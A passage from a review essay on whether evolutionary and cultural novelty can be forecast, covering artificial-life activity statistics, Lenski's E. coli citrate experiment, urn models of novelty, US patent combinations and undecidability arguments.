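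Other agents, which Channon calls rebels, later turned towards a circling agent and held that direction while trying to kill and reproduce. He worked out that one rebel did this using inputs that responded to the same signals the circling agents used to keep one another moving.

Most rebels had networks too complicated for him to understand. Further species seemed to follow, but he could say only that they shared some features with the earlier ones and differed in others. He considers it a significant weakness of Geb that, in practice, nobody can understand or even identify its new behaviours as they emerge. He recommends building future systems whose behaviour is easier to see, perhaps by evolving the agents' bodies as well as their networks.

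Nobody could infer any of this from the activity curve, which rises in the same way whether long-lasting growth rules help an agent kill, mate or get out of the way. Someone who had seen several runs could have predicted the circling killers, but only because they had appeared in every previous run, which was not true of the later species.

Channon got more information from a simpler graph of how many agents were killing and how many were reproducing. These numbers shifted as one dominant species gave way to another. The graph worked because he knew to count killing, which was one of the five actions he had built into Geb.

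The activity statistics would also have been late, because a component gains at most one point per record and so needs at least 30,000 steps to score 30.

### Why diversity stops growing in Ecolab

Geb's size limited its diversity. In Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem by Russell Standish, the limit comes from how species interact. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a model in which each species' growth depends on the populations of the species it is connected to, and mutation keeps adding new species.

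When mutation is rare, unviable species die out and the rest settle into a stable ecosystem. Activity then grows without limit, although almost no new species appear. When mutation is very frequent, species disappear too quickly to build up activity. Between these extremes, successful new species roughly balance extinctions. Diversity remains bounded in every case.

Standish's explanation is that connectivity, the proportion of possible links between species that exist, has to fall as the number of species rises. But a new species in Ecolab inherits its parent's links and is as likely to gain one as to lose one, so connectivity stays about the same and the number of species can't keep growing. He suggests that a different rule might remove the limit, such as one under which a mutant does not compete with its parent.

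Standish also suggests that the breakup of continents, rather than better adaptation, could explain some of the growth of diversity in the fossil record. The number of species an area can support grows roughly as the area to the power 0.3. If a supercontinent breaks into six equal pieces with almost no migration between them, each piece supports $(1/6)^{0.3}$ times as many species as the whole did, so all six support $6\times(1/6)^{0.3}=6^{0.7}$, or about 3.5 times the original number. He calls this a very rough calculation, but notes that it would account for a significant part of the growth since the Permian. The biosphere was placed in class 3 because of its rising diversity, so that result may be partly due to the movement of continents.

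### The MODES toolbox

Replacing the mean with the median does not fully solve the problem of components that merely persist. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2018) point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that if selection preserves just over half of a system's components unchanged, the median will rise forever, regardless of what happens to the rest. This could apply to Geb, although its positive new activity shows that new components were still becoming established.

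Their toolbox replaces the single classification with four measurements. To remove unsuccessful mutants without using a shadow, it first marks every organism at one moment, waits a set number of generations and keeps only the genomes that still have living descendants. It then reduces each of these genomes to the sites that affect fitness.

Change is the number of remaining genomes that were absent from the previous sample, and novelty is the number that were absent from all earlier samples. A population that alternates between two old genomes has nonzero change but no novelty. Complexity is the largest number of fitness-affecting sites in any one genome. Ecological potential is the Shannon entropy of the remaining genotypes, which is high when many of them coexist in similar numbers.

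Dolson and colleagues tried the measurements on two systems. One was the NK landscape, in which an organism is a string of bits, usually 20 in this study, and a randomly generated table determines its fitness. When organisms had to share fitness with similar organisms, change increased but novelty at the end of the run did not, presumably because the population was returning to genomes it had already found. A higher mutation rate increased novelty but reduced complexity.

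The other system was Avida, a world of self-copying programs. When programs earned extra processing time for performing logical operations, complexity kept rising. Without those rewards, complexity rose quickly, fell and then levelled off, because the programs gained only by copying themselves more efficiently.

These results show why several measurements are better than one. Together, they let an observer distinguish novelty from repetition, and a population of many simple organisms from one that contains a complicated organism. But the complexity score counts the sites that affect fitness and doesn't measure what those sites do, so a high score could belong to a harmless program or a destructive one. The measurements also lag behind evolution, because a genome had to leave descendants for 200 generations before it counted in the basic NK runs, and for at least 500 in Avida.

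### Flow-Lenia and random Boolean networks

Researchers now also use evolutionary activity to search for interesting worlds. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) study a grid world in which matter flows from place to place and carries its own rules of behaviour. Like Maley's proposal, their activity measure rewards spreading instead of age. Whenever the share of matter carrying a particular set of rules increases, the program squares the increase and adds it to the total.

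The total depends on how often the program takes samples. If a share grows from 10 to 30 per cent between two samples, it adds $0.2^2=0.04$. With an extra sample at 20 per cent, the same growth adds $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$.

Michel and colleagues used a search program that generated its own targets for activity and for visual and spatial complexity, then altered the settings of whichever earlier world had come closest to each target. They divided the range of possible results into cells, and the search reached 576 of them, compared with 205 for random sampling. They then ran each of 40 worlds at six sizes and for seven lengths of time. Total activity rose with size and duration, but activity per unit of matter and per time step generally fell, so the direction of the trend depends on whether the observer corrects for scale.

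Several of the largest worlds contained coherent patterns bigger than the entire original grid, while the small worlds contained nothing comparable. Michel and colleagues still relied on videos to recognise behaviours, including large patterns that seemed to feed on smaller ones. They also judged that the worlds scoring highest on any single measure were not the most interesting.

In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) criticise activity statistics because researchers must choose the components in advance, and because a component can acquire a new function while it persists. The second problem matters more for safety, because if an old, harmless component becomes dangerous in a new setting, its counter still rises by one per step as before. They also argue that MODES works only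 in specific systems and that some of its measurements make sense only in Avida. This seems too strong, since Dolson and colleagues also used all four MODES measurements on NK landscapes.

López-Díaz and colleagues propose an alternative measure, Ω, that does not require a list of components. They tested it on networks of 100 nodes, in which each node's next state depends on the states of other nodes. Ω is high when a network spends long periods in several different repeating cycles. It is zero if the network settles into one cycle or never repeats itself. They present Ω as a measure of only one aspect of open-ended evolution. Because their networks have a fixed set of nodes, Ω as they currently apply it can't capture a change that introduces new variables.

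## Bacteria whose fitness could be forecast and whose new trait could not

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment tested a forecast against later data, which nobody did with forecasts from the fossil record or the artificial worlds. It began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all founded from a single clone. The aggregate measure is the populations' average fitness, which Lenski's group learned to predict thousands of generations ahead. One population also gained an ability that the species normally lacks, with no earlier sign of it in the fitness measurements.

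### Twelve populations and a freezer

The bacteria live in flasks of liquid in which glucose is the scarce nutrient. Every day a researcher moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold over roughly 6.6 generations. The temperature and the recipe for the medium stay the same. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample of each population, which they can revive later. The populations had reached 73,500 generations when the Covid-19 pandemic forced a pause, according to *The stagnation paradox* (2021).

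To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain and let the two compete in the usual medium. The competitors carry different versions of a harmless genetic marker, which gives them colonies of different colours on an indicator plate. The researchers count both kinds at the start and at the end. Relative fitness $w$ is the ratio of the two growth rates:

$$w=\frac{\ln(\text{growth factor of the evolved bacteria})}{\ln(\text{growth factor of the reference strain})}.$$

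If the evolved bacteria multiply 150-fold while the reference strain multiplies 50-fold, then $w=\ln 150/\ln 50$, or about 1.28.

This number measures success in competition. *The stagnation paradox* points out that people often misread it as meaning that evolved bacteria do better alone. When grown separately, the evolved populations produce fewer but larger cells than their ancestor.

### A forecast from the first 20,000 generations

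Twenty years ago, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (2019), a biologist might have expected the populations to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, tested this idea by comparing two curves. One is a hyperbola, which levels off, and the other is a power law, which slows down but has no upper limit. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fits to the first 50,000 generations, where $t$ is the number of generations:

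$$w_{\text{hyperbola}}=1+\frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431},\qquad w_{\text{power}}=(0.00515\,t+1)^{0.0950}.$$

The hyperbola can never exceed 1.70. The power law gives a fitness of 1.46 at 10,000 generations, 1.55 at 20,000 and 1.66 at 40,000, so fitness rises more and more slowly. It would reach only about 2.25 after a million generations.

Wiser and colleagues also fitted both curves to data from only the first 20,000 generations. The hyperbola consistently underestimated the later gains, while the power law predicted them accurately up to generation 50,000, more than twelve years of daily transfers later. But they already had the later measurements when they chose the two curves, so they did not make the prediction in advance.

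The 2015 study was a stricter test because it added 10,000 generations. Lenski and his co-workers ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. They used a reference strain from generation 40,000 instead of the ancestor, because small differences are easier to measure between closely matched competitors.

| Generations | Observed gain | Power law | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
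| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Whole interval | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

Only the middle row covers a period that was not used to fit the curves. The power law's prediction for that period was too low, but not significantly so ($p=0.08$), whereas the hyperbola clearly failed. Over the whole interval, the power law's error was marginally significant. Its forecast was therefore good but slightly too low, and the expected slowdown did not appear.

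Wiser and colleagues derived the power law from two known effects. Lineages with different useful mutations compete, so many of these mutations are lost, and a useful mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fit. However, *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone provides little basis for choosing between rival explanations, including some in which mutations do not affect one another's benefits. The evidence from other organisms is weaker. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (2018) compared models on yeast that had evolved for about 500 generations and found that the power law was the most probable, but the data did not rule out any of its rivals.

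The average also leaves out differences between populations. At generation 60,000, a typical pair differed in fitness by several per cent. The three fittest of the nine had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal. The least fit had improved the least since generation 40,000, although under diminishing returns it should have had the most room to improve.

### A new food source

The medium contains about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. The recipe dates from 1950, when microbiologists found that extra citrate made penicillin more lethal and so helped them isolate certain mutants. Later laboratories adopted the recipe and left the citrate in. *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present, which is one of the traits microbiologists use to define the species.

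Shortly before generation 31,500, about 15 years into the experiment, bacteria in one population began to use citrate weakly. Researchers had reported only one such mutant in the species before. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, investigated how the trait had evolved. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that none of the other eleven populations had acquired it some 20 years later.

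By generation 33,000, some descendants could use all the citrate in the flask each day, and the population grew several-fold. The citrate users eliminated much of the population's diversity, as *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes, but one group that could not use citrate survived alongside them. Waste products accumulated, and by generation 36,000 some of the citrate users had evolved a high mutation rate.

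These changes also made the fitness measure unusable for that population, because the outcome of a competition now depended strongly on the culture's density and how common each type was. Wiser and colleagues therefore excluded the population from their curve from that point on. The 2015 study excluded it too, along with two populations that no longer formed colonies suitable for counting. There were good technical reasons for this, but the smooth average after generation 33,000 therefore omits the experiment's most important event.

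The fitness gains that the power law predicts may not occur in the new niche. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (2020) describes citrate users that evolved for another 2,500 generations, some with citrate as their only food and others in the original medium. Some of these populations apparently became less fit, and many of their cells died.

### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

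The trait may have taken so long to appear because it required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it may have required earlier "potentiating" mutations, which make a later innovation more likely. To test these explanations, Blount and his colleagues used the frozen samples to restart the population from 16 points in its history and let it evolve again thousands of times. If one rare mutation had been enough, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate users.

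The ability to use citrate evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, and even then rarely. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, also reports finding no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. At 95 per cent confidence, the ancestral result means that fewer than about one ancestral cell in 2.8 trillion would be a detectable citrate user.

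Blount and his co-workers found the genetic mechanism in 2012 by sequencing 29 clones. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it is normally switched off when oxygen is present. In the first citrate users, a stretch of DNA had been copied and inserted next to the original, which placed one copy of *citT* beside a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. The protein exports a molecule such as succinate for every citrate it imports, so the cell needs a supply of succinate to keep importing citrate. A later mutation activated another gene, *dctA*, whose protein brings succinate back in, and this made citrate a major source of food.

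Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted an active copy of *citT* into bacteria from different periods and measured its effect on fitness. The results for the lineage that led to the citrate users were surprising:

| Bacteria from | Effect of active *citT* on fitness |
|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% (barely distinguishable from zero) |
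| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% |

The first step towards citrate use was therefore probably slightly beneficial at the start of the experiment. It didn't spread because bacteria with much more beneficial mutations for growth on glucose would have displaced any early citrate users. Some of those glucose mutations then made active *citT* harmful. Later mutations removed the harm, and by generation 29,000 the remaining improvements on glucose were so small that bacteria with a 2.4 per cent advantage from citrate could compete. In 2011 Blount had concluded that the earlier mutations made the mutation to citrate use more frequent. Leon and colleagues' results place more emphasis on whether a new citrate user could survive long enough to improve.

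Leon and colleagues have identified candidates for the potentiating mutations but not a complete list. Two of them, in the genes *arcB* and *gltA*, improve growth on acetate, a waste product of glucose, and appeared at about the time active *citT* stopped being harmful. Removing the *gltA* mutation from the earliest known citrate user makes the duplication highly damaging. Both mutations spread because of their immediate benefit, and nobody could have inferred from that benefit that they would later help the bacteria use citrate.

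### What the fitness curve showed beforehand

The power law predicts that a typical population's mean fitness will rise by about half a per cent between generations 30,000 and 31,500, whether or not the population is about to acquire a new trait. The first citrate users were also too rare to change the mean measurably. They had an advantage of about 2.2 per cent over otherwise identical bacteria, so even if they had made up 1 per cent of the population, they would have raised its mean fitness by only about 0.02 per cent. According to Leon and colleagues, the smallest difference that fitness competitions can detect is around 1 per cent.

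The slowdown in fitness gains allowed a slightly useful new trait to survive, though an observer would probably have taken it as a sign that the bacteria had few new traits left to evolve. But gains slowed in all twelve populations and only one began to use citrate, so no one could have used the slowdown to predict where or when the trait would appear.

A record of past cases would not have helped much either, because none of the populations had acquired the ability by generation 31,000. At 95 per cent confidence, that absence is consistent with any rate from zero to about one case every 10,000 generations across all the populations combined.

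A direct test would have been more useful. Citrate was a known ingredient of the medium, so a researcher could have decided in advance to test samples regularly for the ability to use it. The earliest known citrate user comes from generation 31,500, and the population expanded shortly after generation 33,000, so a sufficiently sensitive test could have detected the ability more than seven months before the expansion. But the researcher would have had to choose the right test. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, found that three other populations had come to need citrate for their best growth on glucose, because it helps them obtain iron. A test for growth on citrate alone would have missed this dependence.

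### Citrate use within weeks

In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Minnich, Hovde and colleagues challenged the idea that citrate use is inherently rare, after quickly obtaining citrate users by selecting for them directly. In several such experiments reviewed by Leon and colleagues, researchers starved *E. coli* for days or weeks with citrate present and obtained strong citrate users within eight weeks, compared with 15 years in Lenski's long-term experiment. The mutations they identified activated *citT* and *dctA*, the same two genes as in Lenski's experiment.

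Leon and colleagues reply that starvation removes both obstacles they had found. When the only available food is citrate, a cell that cannot use it does not multiply, so even a weak first version of the trait is a large advantage. A mutation that slows the start of growth no longer matters, and no competitor can get ahead by using glucose better. In Lenski's experiment the bacteria get fresh glucose every day, so both obstacles remain.

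This explanation of the difference is convincing, but it also limits what the long-term experiment can show about unpredictability. Someone who knew about the two genes could have forecast fairly confidently that the trait would evolve under starvation, and even by what mechanism. They could not have forecast when it would appear in Lenski's experiment, or in which population. Still, if someone had starved the ancestor in the presence of citrate in 1988, they would probably have learned within weeks that it could evolve the trait. Deliberately selecting for a feared ability can show that it is possible long before it arises by itself.

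### Contingency, convergence and class-level forecasts

The experiment bears on an old dispute about how much evolution depends on accidents. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding and replaying the "tape of life". He thought the result would be utterly different and doubted that anything like humans would reappear. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris emphasizes convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. In his view, "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His examples in *Evolution* (2010) include the rotating motors that propel bacteria and archaea, distantly related microbes that evolved them independently.

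*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) explains that Gould used "contingency" in two senses. An outcome may be unpredictable even from identical starting conditions, or it may depend on a particular earlier history. The citrate trait is contingent in both senses, since twelve initially identical populations diverged and the trait evolved again only in replays started from later samples.

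A review of 51 laboratory studies of 17 species found that replicate populations often reached similar fitness but differed more in their physical traits and still more in their genes. In one of the clearest cases, researchers took bacteria from Lenski's twelve populations at generation 2,000 and moved them from glucose to maltose, a different sugar. Their fitness varied greatly at first but largely converged within 1,000 generations. Such convergence helps explain why average fitness is easier to forecast than the mutations that produce it.

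Some useful forecasts fall between the aggregate trend and the single mutation, and predict which class of mutation will occur. *Bacterial Evolution in High-Osmolarity Environments* (2020) describes an experiment in which 115 *E. coli* populations adapted to 42°C over about 2,000 generations. They accumulated more than 1,300 mutations, and almost none appeared in more than one population, but the mutations tended to affect the same genes and groups of genes. A researcher who had seen the first hundred populations could have predicted fairly well which genes would change in the other fifteen.

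Current fitness can be a misleading guide to which lineage will survive. In another of Lenski's populations, the lineage that eventually took over had earlier been less fit than a rival that went extinct. Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from both and found that the eventual winners were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. In another study, Meyer and colleagues found that a virus evolved the ability to enter *E. coli* through a different receptor only after particular mutations had occurred in the bacteria, so monitoring the virus alone would have missed a condition for the new route of infection.

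Researchers have also replayed evolution in populations of self-copying programs, where they can control every parameter and reconstruct the history perfectly. Taylor and Hallam (1998) reran such a system with different random numbers. Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved evolved programs to new environments and found that the programs adapted quickly, although their history still affected their fitness. This finding broadly matches the results with bacteria on maltose.

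Convergence in nature is harder to use for forecasting because biologists usually notice it after the fact. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but Blount and colleagues point out in their 2018 review that nobody knows how many lineages faced similar conditions without evolving them. Elephants, chameleons and octopuses have no counterparts in other lineages. In the laboratory, researchers can count the failures as well as the successes, and so far only one of the twelve populations in Lenski's experiment has evolved aerobic growth on citrate.

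## Human inventions and the rate at which new things appear

Only one of Lenski's twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate, and one case is too few to show how often such new traits appear. Records of human activity contain millions of new items, including words, songs and patents. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* that human culture is open-ended, much as genetic evolution is, because it keeps producing new things without a preset limit. In many of these records, new items appear at a regular rate, and a simple model shows how this can happen even when nobody can predict the next item.

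### Heaps' law

Most of the words on the first page of a novel are new to the text, but few of those on the last page are. Heaps' law describes how the number of distinct items, $D$, grows with the number of observations, $N$:

$$D(N)\propto N^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta\le 1.$$

An observation might be a word in a book or a song someone plays. An item counts as new the first time it occurs in the sequence, even if it existed before.

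If $\beta$ is below 1, new items become rarer but never stop appearing. Suppose $\beta=0.5$ and a record contains 100 distinct items after 10,000 observations. When the record is four times as long, at 40,000 observations, it should contain $4^{0.5}=2$ times as many distinct items, or about 200. Over the same stretch, the average gap between new items grows from 200 observations to 400.

The law relates the number of new items to the number of observations rather than to elapsed time, so forecasting how many new items will exist by a given date also requires forecasting how much people will read, listen or invent before then.

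### The urn model with triggering

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) explains Heaps' law using the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from what already exists. For a babbling infant, this set contains only a few words (*Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws*, 2018). Each novelty adds others to the set.

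Their model starts with an urn of $N_0$ balls, all of different colours. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, records its colour, and puts it back with $\rho$ more balls of the same colour. If that colour has not been drawn before, they also add $\nu+1$ balls in colours new to the urn. So $\rho$ sets how strongly each draw favours the same colour in later draws, and $\nu$ sets how many new possibilities each novelty opens.

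The first draw of a colour uses up one undrawn colour and adds $\nu+1$ others, so the number of undrawn colours rises by $\nu$. After $t$ draws and $D$ novelties, the chance that the next draw is new is

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\frac{N_0+\nu D}{N_0+(\nu+1)D+\rho t}.$$

The long-run growth depends on which of the two numbers is larger:

$$D(t)\sim\begin{cases}t^{\nu/\rho} & \text{if } \nu<\rho\\ t/\log t & \text{if } \nu=\rho\\ t & \text{if } \nu>\rho.\end{cases}$$

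When $\nu$ is below $\rho$, most draws are eventually repeats, so $D$ becomes small compared with $t$. The chance of a novelty is then close to $\nu/\rho$ times the share of past draws that were new, which produces Heaps' law with exponent $\nu/\rho$. When $\nu$ is above $\rho$, the share of draws that are new approaches a constant, $(\nu-\rho)/(\nu+1)$. With $\rho=2$ and $\nu=5$, for example, that share is one half. When $\nu$ equals $\rho$, novelties become rarer, but more slowly than under Heaps' law with any exponent below 1.

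This result depends on triggering. In an earlier urn model by Hoppe, new colours appear but don't trigger others, and *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) notes that the number of colours then grows only logarithmically. If such an urn had produced 100 colours after 10,000 draws, it would have about 115 after 40,000, instead of 200.

The exact number of colours each novelty adds matters much less. Tria and colleagues let $\nu$ and $\rho$ vary randomly from step to step, in one case with occasional enormous values, and the growth law still depended on their averages.

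The equation for $dD/dt$ includes the number of undrawn colours but not their identities. Every undrawn ball is equally likely to be the next novelty, so no guess is better than a random one. With $\nu=1$ and $\rho=2$, an urn that started with only a few balls holds about 100 undrawn colours after 100 novelties and about 200 after 200. The chance of naming the next new colour correctly therefore falls from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, while the number of novelties continues along the same curve. Many of the colours that will appear later are not in the urn yet.

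### Books, songs and software projects

Tria and colleagues compared the model with four kinds of records and fitted an exponent to each curve:

| Record | What counts as new | Exponent | Increase in novelties when the record becomes four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | A word's first appearance | 0.45 | 1.9 times |
| Last.fm, by artist | A listener's first play of an artist | 0.56 | 2.2 times |
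| Last.fm, by song | A listener's first play of a song | 0.68 | 2.6 times |
| Wikipedia | A contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 | 2.9 times |
| del.icio.us, a bookmarking site | A new tag | 0.78 | 2.9 times |

Tria and colleagues also tested whether one novelty leads to related ones. They grouped songs by songwriter and Wikipedia pages by the page that first linked to them, then compared the real sequences with shuffled copies. Related items were closer together in the real sequences than in the shuffled ones. To reproduce this clustering in their urn model, they gave a shared label to colours that enter the urn together and made a draw from one group more likely to be followed by another from the same group.

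This clustering allows a modest class-level forecast. After a listener discovers a songwriter, they will probably hear more of that songwriter's songs soon. But this forecast can be made only after the first song, so it can't predict the first member of a new group.

Tria and colleagues fitted the exponents to whole sequences, which shows that the law describes past data but doesn't test whether it can forecast. Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025) come closer to testing this in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*. They studied seven sequences, including 14 million actions on the software site GitHub and a week of Twitter hashtags, and found that once a sequence is long enough, the fitted exponent no longer depends on its length. Someone with a long early stretch of a sequence could therefore have estimated the later exponent.

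The simple power law can still mislead a forecaster who uses it too early. In a version of the urn that adds the same number of balls at every step, Santoro and colleagues derive the average count as

$$D(t)=\frac{N_0}{\nu}\left[\left(1+\frac{\rho t}{N_0}\right)^{\nu/\rho}-1\right].$$

With $\nu=1$, $\rho=2$ and a large initial stock of $N_0=10{,}000$ colours, the formula gives about 7,320 novelties after 10,000 draws and 20,000 after 40,000. A forecaster who knew the exponent was 0.5 and doubled the first figure would have predicted 14,640. The fitted values of $N_0$ for the real sequences range from about 2,000 to 42 million, so this problem also affects forecasts for real data.

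In the earlier example of 50 independent items a month, the relative error shrank as the forecast covered a longer period. In these records, however, the typical spread between comparable sequences stays at about the same percentage of the mean, because the variance of the number of novelties grows roughly with the square of the mean, a pattern known as Taylor's law. If sequences averaging 100 novelties typically differ from that average by 20, those averaging 200 will differ by about 40. If novelties arrived independently, the differences would be about 10 and 14. In the urn, much of this spread comes from luck in the early draws, so a forecaster who has watched one sequence for some time can predict it more accurately than these figures suggest.

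Santoro and colleagues also tested the urn against the waits between novelties. With parameters fitted only to the growth curve, it reproduced the waits on GitHub and Twitter but produced too few long waits for the collections of books and Wikipedia pages. The long waits appeared when the researchers simulated each book or page separately and joined the results end to end. A smooth curve of total novelties can therefore come from a mixture of separate processes, and anyone estimating the wait for the next novelty would need to know whether the system is such a mixture.

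### Two centuries of US patents

Unlike an old song that someone plays for the first time, a patented invention is supposed to be new to the world. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with one or more of about 161,000 codes for the technologies that make it new. Youn and colleagues treated these codes as a vocabulary and counted how often a patent used a combination that no earlier patent had used.

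Patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially until about 1870. New codes then became much rarer, but new combinations kept pace with patents:

$$\Delta C=0.6\,\Delta P,$$

where $\Delta P$ is the number of additional patents and $\Delta C$ the number of additional combinations. About 600 of the next 1,000 patents should therefore combine technologies in a new way, and the other 400 should reuse an existing combination. Youn and colleagues consider the ratio "arguably invariant" over the whole period. But they fitted it to cumulative totals, and more than half of all the patents date from after 1980, so the fit could conceal slower or faster decades.

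The ratio barely helps identify the combinations. A set of 161,000 codes contains about 13 billion pairs and nearly 700 trillion triples. Inventors use some codes and combinations very often and others hardly at all, and older codes have no clear advantage over newer ones. Youn and colleagues suggest that established professions and markets, or the technologies themselves, may restrict what people try, but they leave the question open.

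The kinds of combinations changed while the overall ratio held steady. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes drew all of them from one broad class of technology. This share fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, then rose from around 1970 and returned to about half. A forecaster in the 1960s who expected combinations across classes to remain dominant would have been wrong.

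Wide-ranging combinations are not a reliable sign of importance either. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, has 24 codes, 20 of them in the same class. Someone worried about genetic engineering could have used the 0.6 ratio to estimate how many new combinations to expect, but not which technologies they would involve.

These figures also benefit from hindsight. When the Patent Office introduces a code, it reclassifies earlier patents that used the technology. The historical data therefore include codes that didn't exist when examiners first read the patents. A forecaster at the time would have had a different list, with the newest technologies either missing or filed under older headings.

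A forecaster who knows that inventions arise by combination still needs to measure how quickly they accumulate. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* notes that if new technologies come mainly from combining old ones, as the economist Brian Arthur believes, their number should grow faster than exponentially. Youn and colleagues instead found exponential growth in the early decades, followed by a sharp slowdown in new codes.

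### Citations as evolutionary activity

In *Darwinian evolution of culture as reflected in patent records*, Packard and Bedau, with Buchanan, also applied their activity statistics to more than three million US patents issued between 1976 and 2009. They treated a citation by a later patent as a form of reproduction, so a patent's activity is the total number of citations it has received. In their neutral shadow, patents appear on the same dates and make the same number of citations, but cite earlier patents at random.

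The most heavily cited real patents received orders of magnitude more citations than any in the shadow. The top ten all concerned ink-jet printing, stents (tubes that hold blood vessels open) or the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for rapidly copying DNA. Buchanan and colleagues then corrected for the growing number of citations per patent and for differences between fields. They also gave less weight to citations from the same company, which sharply lowered the ink-jet patents' scores because most belonged to Canon and cited one another. These adjustments changed the order, but the same three technologies stayed near the top.

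Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the content of these patents explains their success. The comparison rules out one kind of chance, in which every earlier patent is equally likely to be cited. It doesn't rule out a process in which patents attract citations because they already have many. In the urn model, some colours become far more common than others although no colour has any advantage except early luck. A shadow model in which cited patents became more likely to be cited again would have been a harder test.

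They also argue that the three technologies were "door-opening", meaning that they enabled many different kinds of innovation. To test this, they gave more weight to citations from distant fields. A citation from the same narrow category counts as 2, while one from a completely different field counts as 33. The three technologies remained at the top, but this is limited evidence for the claim because a very popular patent can score highly even if it enabled few kinds of innovation. For example, a patent with 1,000 citations from its own category would score 2,000, while one with 50 citations from completely different fields would score 1,650.

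On average, patents collect citations at a roughly steady rate over the years, so a forecaster could estimate how many citations a group of recent patents will receive. The forecaster could not have used citations to predict the invention of PCR, because its patents date from 1987 and had no citations until later inventors built on them. Once the count began to rise, an observer could have seen that the technique was becoming important, perhaps early enough to prepare for some of its later uses.

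### Can anyone list the adjacent possible?

The urn and the patent counts don't show whether better data would make particular inventions predictable. Kauffman has argued that it would not, because nobody can list the adjacent possible beforehand. For example, people can use a screwdriver to turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or stab someone, and he sees no rule that would generate every use. Living things also acquire new functions for old parts, so it seems equally impossible to list all their future functions.

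This is a philosophical argument, not a theorem, and it assumes that no fixed description of the world includes everything that could become relevant. The assumption is plausible for human technology but false for many artificial systems. In Maley's 32-bit models, for instance, each species has 32 neighbours that differ from it by one bit, and anyone can list them. The urn model doesn't test Kauffman's claim either, because a program can list the urn's contents at any moment. Tria and colleagues acknowledge that their data show which novelties occurred but not which others were possible.

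Even if Kauffman is right, a class-level forecast doesn't need a complete list of possible uses. A prison can ban screwdrivers because a prisoner might use one as a weapon, without working out what else a screwdriver can do. His argument is a bigger problem when the harm is of a kind nobody has thought of.

The adjacent possible also lets forecasters predict that some inventions can't appear yet. Tria and colleagues point out that people couldn't share videos online when internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. Someone who knows that a harmful invention needs a missing component can watch for that component and may get some early warning. This works only if the forecaster can recognise the necessary components, which nobody could do for the mutations that prepared *E. coli* to use citrate.

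### What the undecidability results rule out

A question is undecidable if no single procedure gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, in which no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. López-Díaz and colleagues cite a proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in a certain class of systems. These systems move in discrete steps through infinitely many possible states without repeating, and each state can be computed from the previous one alone.

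This result goes further than Day's theorem by linking undecidability to open-endedness itself. Day identified when a theory can decide which states evolution will reach. In an open-ended system, no general method can determine in advance every adaptation that will appear.

Real systems may not satisfy the assumptions. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that a finite, isolated, deterministic system must eventually repeat itself. It studies rows of cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. A row of 10 cells has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states, so it must begin to repeat within 1,024 steps, and running it that long shows everything it will ever do.

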